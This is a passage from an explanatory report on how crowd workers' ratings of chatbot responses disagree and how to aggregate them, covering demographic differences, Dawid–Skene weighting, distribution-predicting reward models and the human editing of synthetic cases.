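The best possible response satisfies the first two criteria and avoids the last, for a sum of 20. A response that only names laws scores 12/20, or 0.60. If it also recommends a course of action, its score drops to 2/20, or 0.10.

One worker's +8 counts as much as an average of +4 from 16 workers. This is useful if she alone noticed that the owner never mentioned children, but much less useful if she has an odd fixation. Averaging also hides disagreement, since a criterion that eight workers rate +10 and eight rate −10 contributes nothing to the score. The full version preserves this disagreement in its individual ratings. The core version uses a simpler score, the share of criteria that a response satisfies.

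Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 140 of the prompts with 982 workers, of whom 685 had taken part in the original study and 297 were new. The workers ranked three responses to each prompt. The first was the crowd's favourite from the original study. The second was a rewrite of that favourite with at most three criteria added. The third was a rewrite with the same number of revisions that aimed only to be clearer and more helpful.

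Individual workers preferred the higher-scoring response just over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average order more often, for 75% of pairs with the full version and 76% with the core. A gap like this is expected when workers disagree. If 65 out of 100 workers prefer response A, a score that favours A matches the crowd's overall preference but is wrong for 35 workers.

On the original four responses, the match with the crowd's order was only 0.61 for the full version and 0.58 for the core, even though the workers had written their criteria after reading those responses. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the two tests are hard to compare because they used different sets of responses. The later test may also have involved less conflict over values, since all three of its responses started from the same popular answer. This could help explain why the full and core versions ordered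 about 90% of pairs the same way.

Workers also disagreed about whether the questions were matters of value. In 47% of assessments, they judged that the right answer depended on a person's values or culture, and in 29% that there was a single correct answer. Two workers who differ on this are likely to interpret the ranking task differently, because one is looking for the correct answer and the other for a response that leaves room for several views.

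### Country, age and other group differences

Several projects have looked at whether workers from the same country or age group agree with each other more often than workers from different groups. If all groups are equally careful, carelessness alone should not produce such a difference.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who talked to 21 language models about subjects they chose and scored the responses with a slider that recorded a number from 1 to 100. The models' ranking depended on whose scores the researchers used. Compared with the overall ranking, palm-2 fell four places among people from the US, llama-7b fell seven in Asia, and mistral-7b rose seven in Africa. But the ranking also changed considerably when the researchers drew random samples of 100 people, so some of the regional shifts may be due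 to chance.

Since people chose their own subjects, regional differences might also reflect what they talked about. To check this, Kirk and colleagues looked for people who asked nearly identical questions. Seven religious and seven non-religious people, for example, asked "Does God exist?" Preferences still varied among people who asked the same thing, although they hadn't necessarily seen the same responses.

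In the US sample, when people saw the most popular model alongside three others, it won 45% of the time, well above the 25% expected by chance, but one of the other models still won more often than not. Averages can also hide which groups are worse off. Letting 100 white Americans choose the model seemed to work slightly better for the US population as a whole than letting a representative 100 choose, but worse for people who weren't white.

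Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, controlled for subject matter by having every worker judge the same conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. After excluding 19 of the 123 workers for poor work, they compared agreement within racial groups. The group that agreed most depended on the statistic. Latine workers ranked highest on a standard reliability measure, while white workers ranked highest on the share who chose the most popular answer.

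Safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of these conversations. In 30%, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe, and in 4% it was the other way round. The experts may have different values from the crowd, but they also write guidelines for safety ratings, so they may have applied a stricter definition of safety.

*GRASP* (2023) compares agreement within a group to agreement between its members and everyone else. An index of 1 means that people agree with outsiders as much as with their own group. On the DICES conversations, the index was 1.05 for millennials, 1.07 for men, 1.14 for Latine workers and 1.26 for white men. Combining race and gender thus revealed more than either did alone. In a second dataset, D3, people aged 18 to 30 had an agreement score of 0.115 with each other and 0.107 with people of other ages. The difference is statistically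 significant but tiny, and both scores are low.

Dividing workers into smaller groups might reveal larger differences, but it also makes estimates less certain. DICES had only 25 white workers after the exclusions, so the result for white men is based on few people. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), the estimated effects for some of the smallest combinations of groups were close to zero, but their intervals ran from roughly −3 to +3, wide enough to include a large difference in either direction.

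A worker's characteristics can explain little of the overall variation in ratings and still matter a lot for borderline items. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), people labelled tweets as sexist or not, and differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variation. Neither gender nor age made a significant difference. But the odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for a Black worker as for a white worker, and 0.46 times as high for a Latino worker. If a white worker has a 50% chance of calling a particular tweet sexist, these ratios imply a chance of about 85% for a Black worker and 32% for a Latino worker. The groups would hardly differ on a tweet that nearly everyone finds sexist. A repository of precedents consists largely of cases that divide opinion more evenly, so it could show bigger group differences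 than a random sample of messages.

Still, a person's demographic group is a poor predictor of their ratings. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained language models to predict how individuals would rate texts and found that demographic details alone weren't enough. The models did better when they learned from the person's own earlier ratings, which reflect differences within groups as well as between them.

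The largest of these studies also found wide variation within countries. As part of the Community Alignment project, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose between four responses to each: a balanced response, one from each end of a value dimension, and a model's default response. In every country, the average person scored near the middle, but many people clearly leaned towards each combination of traditional or secular and survival or self-expression values. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range covered by 21 models' English responses.

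Part of this spread must be noise. Each person saw about 14 prompts across the two dimensions, or seven per dimension if they were equally common. Someone who chose at random would also average near the middle of the 0-to-1 scale, but would score below 0.35 or above 0.65 about a third of the time. Comparing scores from two halves of each person's prompts would show how much of the variation is stable.

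The project's published dataset gives other researchers a better chance to study this. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 workers, who typically had 26 conversations each. At least ten workers judged each of 2,582 prompts. Workers explained their choice for 44% of the comparisons.

### Telling errors from values

Aroyo and colleagues excluded workers who were suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Both are reasonable signs of carelessness, but someone who sincerely believes chatbots should be allowed to say anything would also label every conversation safe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need better ways to separate sincere beliefs from noise. Four tests can help, and each is good at detecting different causes of disagreement.

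Asking workers to rate the same response again mainly detects carelessness. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searched PRISM for workers whose scores for the same content differed by at least 15 points. It found 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical, with differences ranging from 15 to 90 points. Because the search looked only for inconsistent pairs, it can't show how common they are. But a worker whose score moves by 90 points probably wasn't expressing a settled value either time. If the negotiator and the second worker both repeat their scores, carelessness is unlikely to explain their disagreement, but the other causes remain possible.

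The reasons workers give for their rankings help separate misunderstandings from differences in values. In the CoVal data, one user asks whether illegal immigrants are taking jobs from citizens. One worker ranked a free-market response first because, in the worker's view, it clearly states that immigrants provide the necessary documents before getting a job. The response does not contain this claim, and the same worker had just marked it unacceptable. This is an error regardless of one's views on immigration. On the beef question, some workers ranked the response about personal freedom first because it respects individual choice, while another ranked it last because it ignores the effects on society. These workers all describe the response accurately but disagree about what matters.

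Workers may choose a response on instinct and make up a plausible reason afterwards, or have a chatbot write one. Before the conversations in PRISM, people rated how important it was for a model to be, for example, factual or creative. Kirk and colleagues found that these ratings correlated only weakly with the qualities people later gave as reasons for choosing a response. Perhaps people don't know their own priorities, or perhaps the importance of creativity depends on whether the user wants a poem or visa advice.

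If a case is unclear, the project can run a different test by supplying the missing fact. It could show workers the original mobile game message, a version in which many players are children, and a version in which all are adults. Suppose scores for the specific answer are scattered in the original, but workers mostly give it a 5 when many players are children and a 2 when all are adults. Then the disagreement came from different assumptions about the players. If the scores stay scattered in both new versions, the missing fact wasn't the main problem.

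This only works if project staff pick the right fact, which can be hard because workers may have made several assumptions at once. A new fact can also hide a disagreement over values. Two workers might both want a warning when children are involved but disagree about how much a chatbot should protect adults. If the added fact is that children are involved, the two would agree, and staff might wrongly conclude that the original message was just unclear.

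Discussion can reveal facts and considerations that workers overlooked on their own. OpenAI notes that people in its survey judged each behaviour in isolation, so they might rank responses to a request for erotica, for instance, without thinking about the safety of children who use the same chatbot. The company believes that people need more context and more time to deliberate. Kirk and colleagues point out that groups may reach different conclusions after deliberating than researchers would get by asking people one at a time.

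Agreement after a discussion is hard to interpret, though, because a worker may have learned something, given in to the majority or wanted to finish early. To limit this problem, a project could collect private ratings before and after the discussion and ask everyone who changed a rating why. A worker who points to a sentence he had missed was probably correcting an error, while one who only mentions that everyone else disagreed may have been conforming. The later ratings also can't be treated as independent in the Spearman–Brown formula, and they don't represent a public that hasn't had the same discussion.

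In the mobile game case, the negotiator might point to the disclaimer at the start of the specific answer. If the second worker had missed it and now raises his 2 to a 4, the project can treat his original rating as a mistake. If he had seen the disclaimer and keeps his 2 because he expects most business owners to ignore it, the two workers still partly disagree about how owners behave, a factual question the project could study separately. The disagreement comes down to values only if he would give the answer a 2 even when most owners go on to consult a lawyer.

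## Combining many ratings into one judgement

If the second worker keeps his 2 because he believes it is right, the project still has to record a judgement on the answer. Aggregation is the rule that turns several workers' ratings into a single label, score or distribution. Suppose seven workers rate the answer 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2 and 1, and the project counts a rating of 4 or higher as acceptance.

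| Rule | Result for the specific answer |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Appropriate, by 4 votes to 3 |
| Mean | 3.4, so not appropriate |
| Unanimous items only | No judgement, because the project discards the item |
| Vote weighted by accuracy | Depends on how often each worker is right |
| Whole distribution | Three 5s, one 4, two 2s and one 1 |

The same ratings make the answer appropriate under one rule and inappropriate under another, so the choice of rule can decide the case.

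### Votes, averages and unanimity

Majority vote suits questions with a correct answer. If five workers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. On questions of values, though, majority vote can hide a minority's views. Suppose 40% of the public objects to every answer that names specific laws. In a large crowd of raters, the other 60% will outvote them each time, and the repository will look as if nobody had objected.

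The mean reflects how strongly workers feel, but extreme ratings affect it more than moderate ones do. A worker who wants to keep specific answers out of the repository can lower the mean by giving a 1 when a 2 would be honest. This exaggeration doesn't change a majority vote, and it usually doesn't change the median, the middle rating. The median of the seven ratings above is 4, so the answer would pass.

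When a project keeps only unanimous items, the share it keeps depends on how many workers rate each one. If each worker makes the usual choice 80% of the time, five workers will all agree on about 33% of responses and ten workers on about 11%. Adding workers therefore leaves the project with fewer precedents, and most of them concern easy cases.

### Weighting workers by their accuracy

A vote can count for more if it comes from a worker who is usually right. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) gives the general formula, in which $y$ is a possible true label and $\ell_i$ is the label from worker $i$.

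$$P(y \mid \ell_1,\dots,\ell_m) \propto P(y)\prod_{i=1}^{m} P(\ell_i \mid y)$$

Suppose a response is equally likely to be appropriate or inappropriate before anyone votes. A worker who is right 90% of the time then calls it appropriate, and two workers who are each right 60% of the time call it inappropriate.

$$\text{appropriate: } 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.072$$

$$\text{not appropriate: } 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.018$$

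The probability of "appropriate" is 0.072 / 0.090 = 0.80, although a majority vote would produce the opposite label. The calculation amounts to a weighted vote in which a worker who is right with probability $p$ has a weight of $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The more accurate worker has a weight of 2.20 and each of the others has a weight of 0.41, so six of the less accurate workers would be needed to outvote her.

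To use these weights, a project has to know how accurate its workers are. It can count their correct answers to gold questions, whose answers staff fixed in advance. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) tests weights based on known answers alongside weights from the Dawid–Skene algorithm, which needs no known answers and estimates the workers' accuracy and the true labels together. Dawid and Skene developed the algorithm in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) for patient records, where the true answer to a question may be unknown.

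1. The program starts with a guess at each response's label, such as the share of workers who called it appropriate. It can also start with a guess at the workers' accuracy, as in the version that *SkillAggregation* (2024) sets out.
2. Using these guesses, it estimates two rates for each worker: how often she recognises an appropriate response and how often she recognises an inappropriate one. A response with a 60% chance of being appropriate counts as 0.6 of an appropriate response and 0.4 of an inappropriate one.
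3. It estimates what share of all responses is appropriate, which gives $P(y)$.
4. It puts the new rates into the formula above and recalculates the probability for each response.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the numbers hardly change, then gives each response its more likely label.

Two rates per worker are useful because people make different kinds of mistakes. A strict worker's "appropriate" is much stronger evidence than her "not appropriate". With more than two labels, the rates form a table called a confusion matrix, which shows how often the worker gives each label for each true label.

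Dawid–Skene can work very well when true labels exist. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 1,500 items and 12 workers, of whom five were good, five were mediocre, and two were right at most half the time. With three to seven votes per item, Dawid–Skene recovered six to seven percentage points more of the true labels than majority vote. Its lead shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 points without the two worst workers, and grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when workers missed one kind of item more often than the other. But the simulation built in the algorithm's two assumptions, that every item has a true label and that workers' errors are independent.

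### Why a consistent minority looks inaccurate

Both assumptions can fail when workers judge values. For example, ten workers might rate 100 responses and all accept 40 good ones and reject 40 bad ones. The other 20 responses name specific laws, and six workers accept all of these while four reject them all on principle.

If the program starts from the vote shares, each of the 20 responses has a 60% chance of being appropriate. After one round, the program estimates that the six workers rate appropriate responses correctly 100% of the time and the other four 77% of the time. These rates raise the chance that each of the 20 responses is appropriate to 99.3%. That chance soon reaches almost 100%, and the program ends up counting the four workers as wrong on a third of all appropriate responses, although they applied the same principle every time. The estimate rises so fast because the program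 treats the six matching votes as independent evidence, when they may all come from one shared opinion.

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) reports the same problem with real safety ratings, including the DICES conversations. Dawid–Skene treated legitimate disagreement as rater incompetence and put most of the probability on "unsafe". Because the algorithm is designed to find a single true label, the paper does not call this a malfunction. It also notes that more elaborate versions, which can model groups of workers, still assume one true label.

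Workers with very unusual views could fare even worse. In the weighted vote, a worker who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight. This helps in the retail simulation, where an adversarial worker's vote is a reason to believe the opposite. But if a sincere worker disagrees with the majority on most items, her objection to a response will raise the estimated chance that it is appropriate.

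Weighting workers' answers by their accuracy still makes sense for factual questions, such as whether a law the chatbot names exists. A project could do this for factual questions and count all workers' views on appropriateness equally.

### Reward models that predict disagreement

A project that keeps the full distribution of ratings can compute a vote or a mean at any time. However, a standard reward model gives each response only one score, so training may still lose the information about how raters disagreed.

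Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, using 500 new pairs of responses from each of their two datasets. One model learned to predict the workers' combined helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2. The table shows the gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair.

| Workers' judgements of the pair | Average gap in predicted scores |
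|---|---|
| They agreed on a winner | 1.57 |
| Most of them called it a tie | 0.86 |
| Their preferences diverged | 1.22 |
| They had strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |

When workers had strong preferences on both sides, the gap between the two responses' scores was still 85% as large as when they agreed on a winner. Ideally, the gap would be small whenever workers were split. A language model that learns from these scores is pushed towards one response almost as strongly in both cases. Training on every worker's label instead of the combined one made the scoring models less decisive overall, but no better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones.

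A single score, like an average rating, can't distinguish indifferent workers from divided ones, so Zhang and colleagues had models predict distributions instead. One of their models predicts an average and a spread for each response's score, so the difference between two scores also has a spread. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, and one beyond 1.5 in either direction counts as a strong preference. If the average difference is zero and its standard deviation is 0.3, about 90% of workers should call the pair a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, only about 20% should, and about 23% should strongly prefer each response.

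Another of their models predicts what share of workers will give a response each score from 1 to 5. It measures how divisive the response is by multiplying the predicted shares of 1s and 5s.

The researchers compared the models using AUROC. This is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen pair of responses that strongly divided workers as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which workers agreed. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For standard models, the researchers treated a smaller gap between the two responses' scores as a sign of division.

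| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Standard, trained on every label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Average and spread | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Share of workers giving each score | – | 0.648 |

Zhang and colleagues report an improvement of 0.16, which matches the rise from 0.489 to 0.648 on HelpSteer2. The better model picks the divided pair about 65 times out of 100, compared with 49 for the standard model. It is slightly less accurate at predicting which response workers prefer (65.9% versus 67.8%).

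This is real progress from a low starting point. Standard models may also do poorly partly because of how their scores are interpreted. A large reward model from Nvidia got an AUROC of 0.400 on MultiPref, but treating larger gaps, rather than smaller ones, as the sign of division would have given it 0.600, close to the new method's 0.615. These predictions are too unreliable for deciding which cases to delete, but a repository could use them to choose which cases to show to more workers.

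### Five ways of handling disagreement, tested on language models

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how the rule for combining ratings affects the trained language model in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited people in the US and Germany through Prolific and kept 1,095 after excluding about a quarter for failed attention checks, excessive speed or uniform answers. Each worker judged five responses to messages about gender, some of them openly hostile to women. The researchers generated the responses with an uncensored model, sometimes telling it to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy.

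Workers used a five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", to rate whether a response was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive and open, helpful, or biased by stereotypes. They gave 1,761 responses a total of 27,375 ratings across these five qualities, with an average of 3.1 workers per response.

Workers gave different ratings in 85.3% of cases, though this counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as different. They also saw good and bad qualities in the same response. When a response was rated as emotionally aware, it was also rated as toxic 20.8% of the time.

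Ratings also differed between some groups. Ali and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.82 for toxicity ratings by men compared with women, which they describe as men rating responses 18% less toxic. If a woman has a 50% chance of calling a response toxic, a man's chance would be about 45% at that ratio. By the same conversion, if a white worker has a 50% chance of calling a response emotionally aware, a Black worker's chance would be about 59%. Workers within a group still disagreed a lot, with Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group compared.

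The researchers then trained seven small uncensored models on the ratings. In most experiments they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. They compared it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several responses to a message and learns from how each response's reward compares with the group's average. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change from the untrained models.

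| What varied | Version | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Five points | −0.242 |
| | Three points | −0.225 |
| | Two points, without neutral ratings | −0.198 |
| Disagreement | Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| | Use the mean, rounded to a point on the scale | −0.229 |
| | Use the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| | Use one worker's rating | −0.146 |
| | Keep only unanimous responses | −0.039 |
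| Training method, for toxicity and emotional awareness together | DPO | −0.159 |
| | GRPO | −0.020 |

DPO also raised emotional awareness more than GRPO did, by 0.084 compared with 0.029. The scale result is somewhat indirect because no worker saw the shorter scales. The researchers made them by merging points of the five-point scale and, for the two-point version, dropping the neutral ratings.

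Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did. But taking the mean worked about as well as keeping every rating, even though it also reduces the ratings to one number per response. The way majority vote handled ties could explain both results. With about three workers and five possible ratings, there is often no most common rating, and the researchers broke ties at random. If two workers give a 2 and a 5, for example, majority vote picks one of them. Consistent with this explanation, majority vote and a single worker's rating produced similar results.

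The poor result for unanimous responses may also have a simple cause. Workers disagreed about some 85% of responses, so this version had roughly a seventh as many to learn from. Training on random samples of the same size would show whether unanimity itself does any harm.

A larger problem is that the study measured success with a single LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini. Lower toxicity scores from this judge don't show that the trained model represents more people's values. The same doubt applies to the comparisons between groups. Models trained on feedback from white workers scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on feedback from Black workers, and models trained on liberal feedback scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservative feedback. Women's feedback produced 0.035 less toxicity than men's. These differences might mean that some groups give better feedback, or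 only that GPT-4o-mini's scoring of emotional awareness is closer to how those groups would score it. Two human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time, but they checked only 50 responses.

The study gives a practical reason not to use majority vote when three workers rate on a fine scale. Its evidence that keeping minority ratings protects minorities is much weaker, because it didn't measure whether the trained models worked better for minorities.

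### Dawid–Skene in the training of a language model

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, take the opposite approach to Zhang and colleagues on the same two datasets. They assume that each pair of responses has a hidden true preference, which they describe as a statistical device and not a claim that only one answer is correct. They convert every judgement to "A", "B" or "tie", run Dawid–Skene on these labels, and discard the pairs that come out as ties.

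They then give the remaining pairs different weights in training. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the shares of the vote for each response, with reliable workers counting for more and ties left out, the agreement score is

$$s = 1 + P_A\log_2 P_A + P_B\log_2 P_B$$

and the weight in training is $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(s/\lambda)+1)$, where $\lambda$ controls how steeply the weight rises. The table shows the results for five equally reliable workers and $\lambda = 1$.

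| Vote | Agreement score | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

The weight can't fall below 0.5, so an evenly split pair counts at least half as much as a unanimous one. Huang and colleagues also tried using the agreement score itself as the weight, which gives almost no weight to pairs with a 3-to-2 vote. This eliminated the improvement, perhaps because it weakened training as a whole.

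The next table compares versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with DPO on MultiPref. The figures are win rates against older GPT-4 models on two standard benchmarks, where an LLM judge picks the winner. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for response length.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None on preferences | 30.3% | 36.9% |
| Workers' votes, all counted equally | 35.6% | 43.7% |
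| The same, without the pairs workers were least confident about | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Agreement weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Dawid–Skene labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Dawid–Skene labels and agreement weights | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Dawid–Skene accounts for most of the gain. It also increased the share of ties in MultiPref from 12% to 29%, so the researchers trained on far fewer divided pairs. They believe the discarded pairs were noise, but the benchmarks can't show this. An LLM judge with one consistent taste may reward a model for learning from pairs that most people see the same way, whether the discarded pairs were mostly mistakes or mostly honest disagreement. A useful comparison would be to discard the same number of pairs based on split votes alone, without estimating anyone's accuracy.

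The HelpSteer2 results raise a similar question about why the method helps. The public dataset doesn't identify its workers, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone who gave the first rating of an item as one worker, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on, up to six. The method still improved most results. The researchers point out that the six groups had noticeably different scoring habits, but the groups don't correspond to real workers, so the benefit may not come from finding out which real people are reliable.

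The gains were uneven across the two datasets and two base models. The largest was on HelpSteer2 with a training method called SimPO, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 6.1% to 26.1%. That was still below the 36.9% the model had scored before any training on preferences. On MultiPref with DPO, the other base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did slightly worse on Arena-Hard, scoring 77.1% instead of 78.2%.

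MultiPref also shows that reliability scores are hard to interpret. Most of its 227 workers scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and most of those below 0.4 had labelled too few items for a stable estimate. A worker who scores 0.5 may be careless, or may prefer short answers when most others prefer long ones, so project staff should look at a low scorer's ratings before discounting them.

### What to store when workers are split

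Suppose 100 workers judge the specific answer to the mobile game owner, and 60 accept it while 40 reject it. If the project has ruled out carelessness and an unclear message as the main causes of the disagreement, it can drop the case, store the 60–40 split, or store a separate judgement for each community.

Dropping a divisive case makes sense if the repository will serve as a test with right and wrong answers. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should apply a user's stored preferences, includes only clear cases and leaves out those where judgements might vary between cultures. For example, a user who likes jokes presumably doesn't want any in a letter asking a court clerk for more time. Zhang and colleagues also want general benchmarks to leave out divisive items, because a model shouldn't lose points for a defensible choice.

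A repository of precedents differs because users will keep asking for specific legal advice whether or not the project stores a case about it. If the case that divided raters is missing, the system will consult the nearest clear one, perhaps a case where everyone accepted an answer about parking fines, and answer with more confidence than the public's views justify.

Storing the split avoids this false confidence and helps the system choose between responses. If 85 of the 100 workers accept the follow-up question, the system can ask the owner whether children play the game and avoid the disputed answer for now. If both responses were simply labelled "appropriate", the system would have no basis for preferring the question.

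A 60–40 split doesn't tell the system what to do when every response is divisive, so someone has to choose a rule, such as following the majority or avoiding the response with the most strong objections. Writing the rule down separately lets people dispute and change it without collecting new ratings. The split also depends on who took part. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how projects combine labels, cites a finding that changing the make-up of a jury of workers changed 14% of decisions on whether comments were toxic. The project should therefore record who the 100 workers were as well as how they voted.

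The case for separate judgements is that a community can apply a consistent standard even when the whole population doesn't have one. Chen and Zhang made a similar suggestion for their precedents. If most of the 60 are American and most of the 40 are British, the two groups may be thinking of different laws, and a combined verdict would be useless to both.

Demographic groups are often a poor basis for this, as the low agreement within Ali and colleagues' groups suggests. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups workers by how similarly they label the same texts, then combines the labels within each group. In the 100-response example, this would separate the six workers from the four and preserve both positions. The method needs workers who have judged many of the same items, but the judgement task assigns cases at random. When two workers share few items, they may be grouped together by chance.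 The groups also have no names, so the system couldn't match a new user to one.

Even a well-defined community can't settle every question for itself. Its members can decide which answers they want to receive, but the judgement task also covers harm to others, who may be outside the community. For example, a community might accept advice on how to quietly sell players' data, even though the players may belong to a different community.

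Discarded ratings can't be recovered, so a sensible default is to store every rating with an anonymous worker number and any personal details the worker agreed to disclose. The project can then calculate the overall split, as well as separate judgements for groups that are large and consistent enough. It can also later leave a case out of a benchmark.

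## Editing synthetic cases

If a message makes no sense, its stored ratings are useless as a precedent, however carefully the project combined them. Workers can repair such messages in the refinement task.

### Faults in a synthetic case

Feng and colleagues name several causes of weak precedents, including missing details, invented nonsense and a step size that doesn't suit the dimension. A message can also contradict itself or contain a question that no real user would ask. The table gives an example of each fault. All the examples are invented except the phrase "In this scenario", which comes from one of GPT-4's drafts.

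| Fault | Example | What the worker can do |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact is missing | The owner asks whether the company may sell a list of players, but doesn't say what the list contains | Add the fact to the text |
| Two facts conflict | The company collects no data but sells its players' data | Correct the text |
| The dimension doesn't fit the case | A future board member of a bookstore mentions that no minors are involved | Choose another dimension |
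| The step size doesn't fit the dimension | Ten versions of a fact that can only be true or false | Lower the step size |
| Nobody would write the message | A user describes their own company with the words "In this scenario" | Rewrite the text |
| Nobody takes a firm view on the response | The versions differ only in whether ads appear at the top or bottom of the screen | Choose another dimension |

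When a worker changes the dimension or the step size, the model writes new drafts, which may contain new faults. Editing the text directly leaves the other sentences unchanged, so it is safer when only one sentence is wrong.

Workers can spot most of these faults by reading the message. They can't spot a case on which nobody takes a firm view, because one worker can't tell how much others will care. The project has to look for such cases in the ratings.

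Workers should leave a gap in a message if a real user would leave it. The owner of the mobile game, for example, never says whether children play it, and the follow-up question is meant for such messages. If workers filled every gap, no case would seem to need a question, and a system that relied on the repository might learn not to ask. If the missing fact matters, the worker can put it in a separate version of the case.

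### One variation of the mobile game

In GPT-4's variation with data sharing, the user knows more about the law than in the seed case. Smaller details also differ. "Millions of users" became "a large footprint", and someone who runs a popular company became the "proprietor" of a "prominent" one.

A worker could fix this draft by going back to the seed case and adding one sentence: "The companies that place our ads also collect data about players, and they share it with us." The table compares the three versions.

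| Detail | Seed case | GPT-4's draft | Edited case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad providers share data with the company | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Number of players | Millions | Not stated | Millions |
| Children play the game | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Terms of service mention the data sales | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What the user asks about | Legal strategy in general | Privacy laws, advertising norms and user consent | Legal strategy in general |

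Now suppose that seven workers judge the specific answer to each version. These ratings are invented for illustration.

| Version | Ratings of the specific answer | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Seed case | 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4's draft | 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 2 | 4.3 |
| Edited case | 5, 5, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1 | 3.3 |

The ratings of the edited case suggest that data sharing by ad providers makes almost no difference to how appropriate people find the specific answer, and that workers were reacting to a user who seemed to know the law. With only the seed case and the draft, researchers might conclude that people find the answer more appropriate when providers share data. Seven ratings per version are too few to be sure, but a larger project could make the same comparison.

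The comparison works only if all workers see the same answer. If the project generates a new answer for the edited case, nobody can tell whether the edited message or the new answer changed the ratings. The project should also number each version and keep the ratings for each one separate.

### Early measurements: SynthBio and WANLI

Older projects measured what happened when people corrected drafts by language models. Yuan, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2021) built *SynthBio*, a dataset about fictional people, this way. A model drafted lists of attributes, such as birthplace and occupation, and raters corrected them. A model then wrote three biographies from each corrected list, and raters corrected those too.

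| | Attribute lists | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 2,793 | 8,304 |
| Drafts that raters edited | 44% | 55% |
| Drafts that raters found unsalvageable | 2.3% | 43% |
| Average change | 34 characters | 560 characters |
| Average time per draft | 154 seconds | 239 seconds |

Raters edited about 97% of the biographies they kept. The average length fell from 234 words in the drafts to 112 in the final set, so much of the work was probably deleting claims that the model had invented. A synthetic case is shorter than these biographies but less rigid than a list, so editing one may take less effort than editing a biography and more than editing a list. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that editing is faster than writing, but they didn't time anyone writing a biography from scratch.

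The project's plausibility rules would suit a case repository. Under these rules, a fictional person can't die before being born or play the saxophone before its invention. Errors that survived editing included a Korean man who had served in the US military and biographies that switched between "they" and "she" or "he" for the same person, although raters had instructions to correct this switching. Only one rater edited each attribute list, so the project couldn't measure agreement on those edits.

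In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to write pairs of sentences, and assigned two workers to each pair. The workers labelled whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. "1 percent of the seats were vacant", for instance, implies that 99 percent were occupied. Workers labelled 118,724 pairs and could revise or discard any of them. Their instructions were to make minimal revisions that preserved the meaning, and to discard any pair that was offensive or needed a lot of repair.

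| What the two workers did | What the researchers kept |
|---|---|
| At least one discarded the example | Nothing |
| Both revised it | One of the two revisions, chosen at random |
| Only one revised it | Not the revision |
| Neither revised it, and they gave the same label | The example with that label |
| Neither revised it, and they gave different labels | The example with one of the labels, chosen at random |

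This left 107,885 examples, of which 3.54% were revised versions. That percentage leaves out every revision that only one worker made, so it doesn't show that workers rarely edited. If two workers decided independently whether to revise, each would have had to revise about 19% of the examples to produce 3.54%. Workers probably noticed many of the same bad examples, so the true rate should be lower than 19%, but it could still be several times 3.54%.

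Cohen's kappa for the labels was 0.60, calculated only on examples that neither worker revised. It therefore doesn't measure whether workers agreed on how to repair a bad example.

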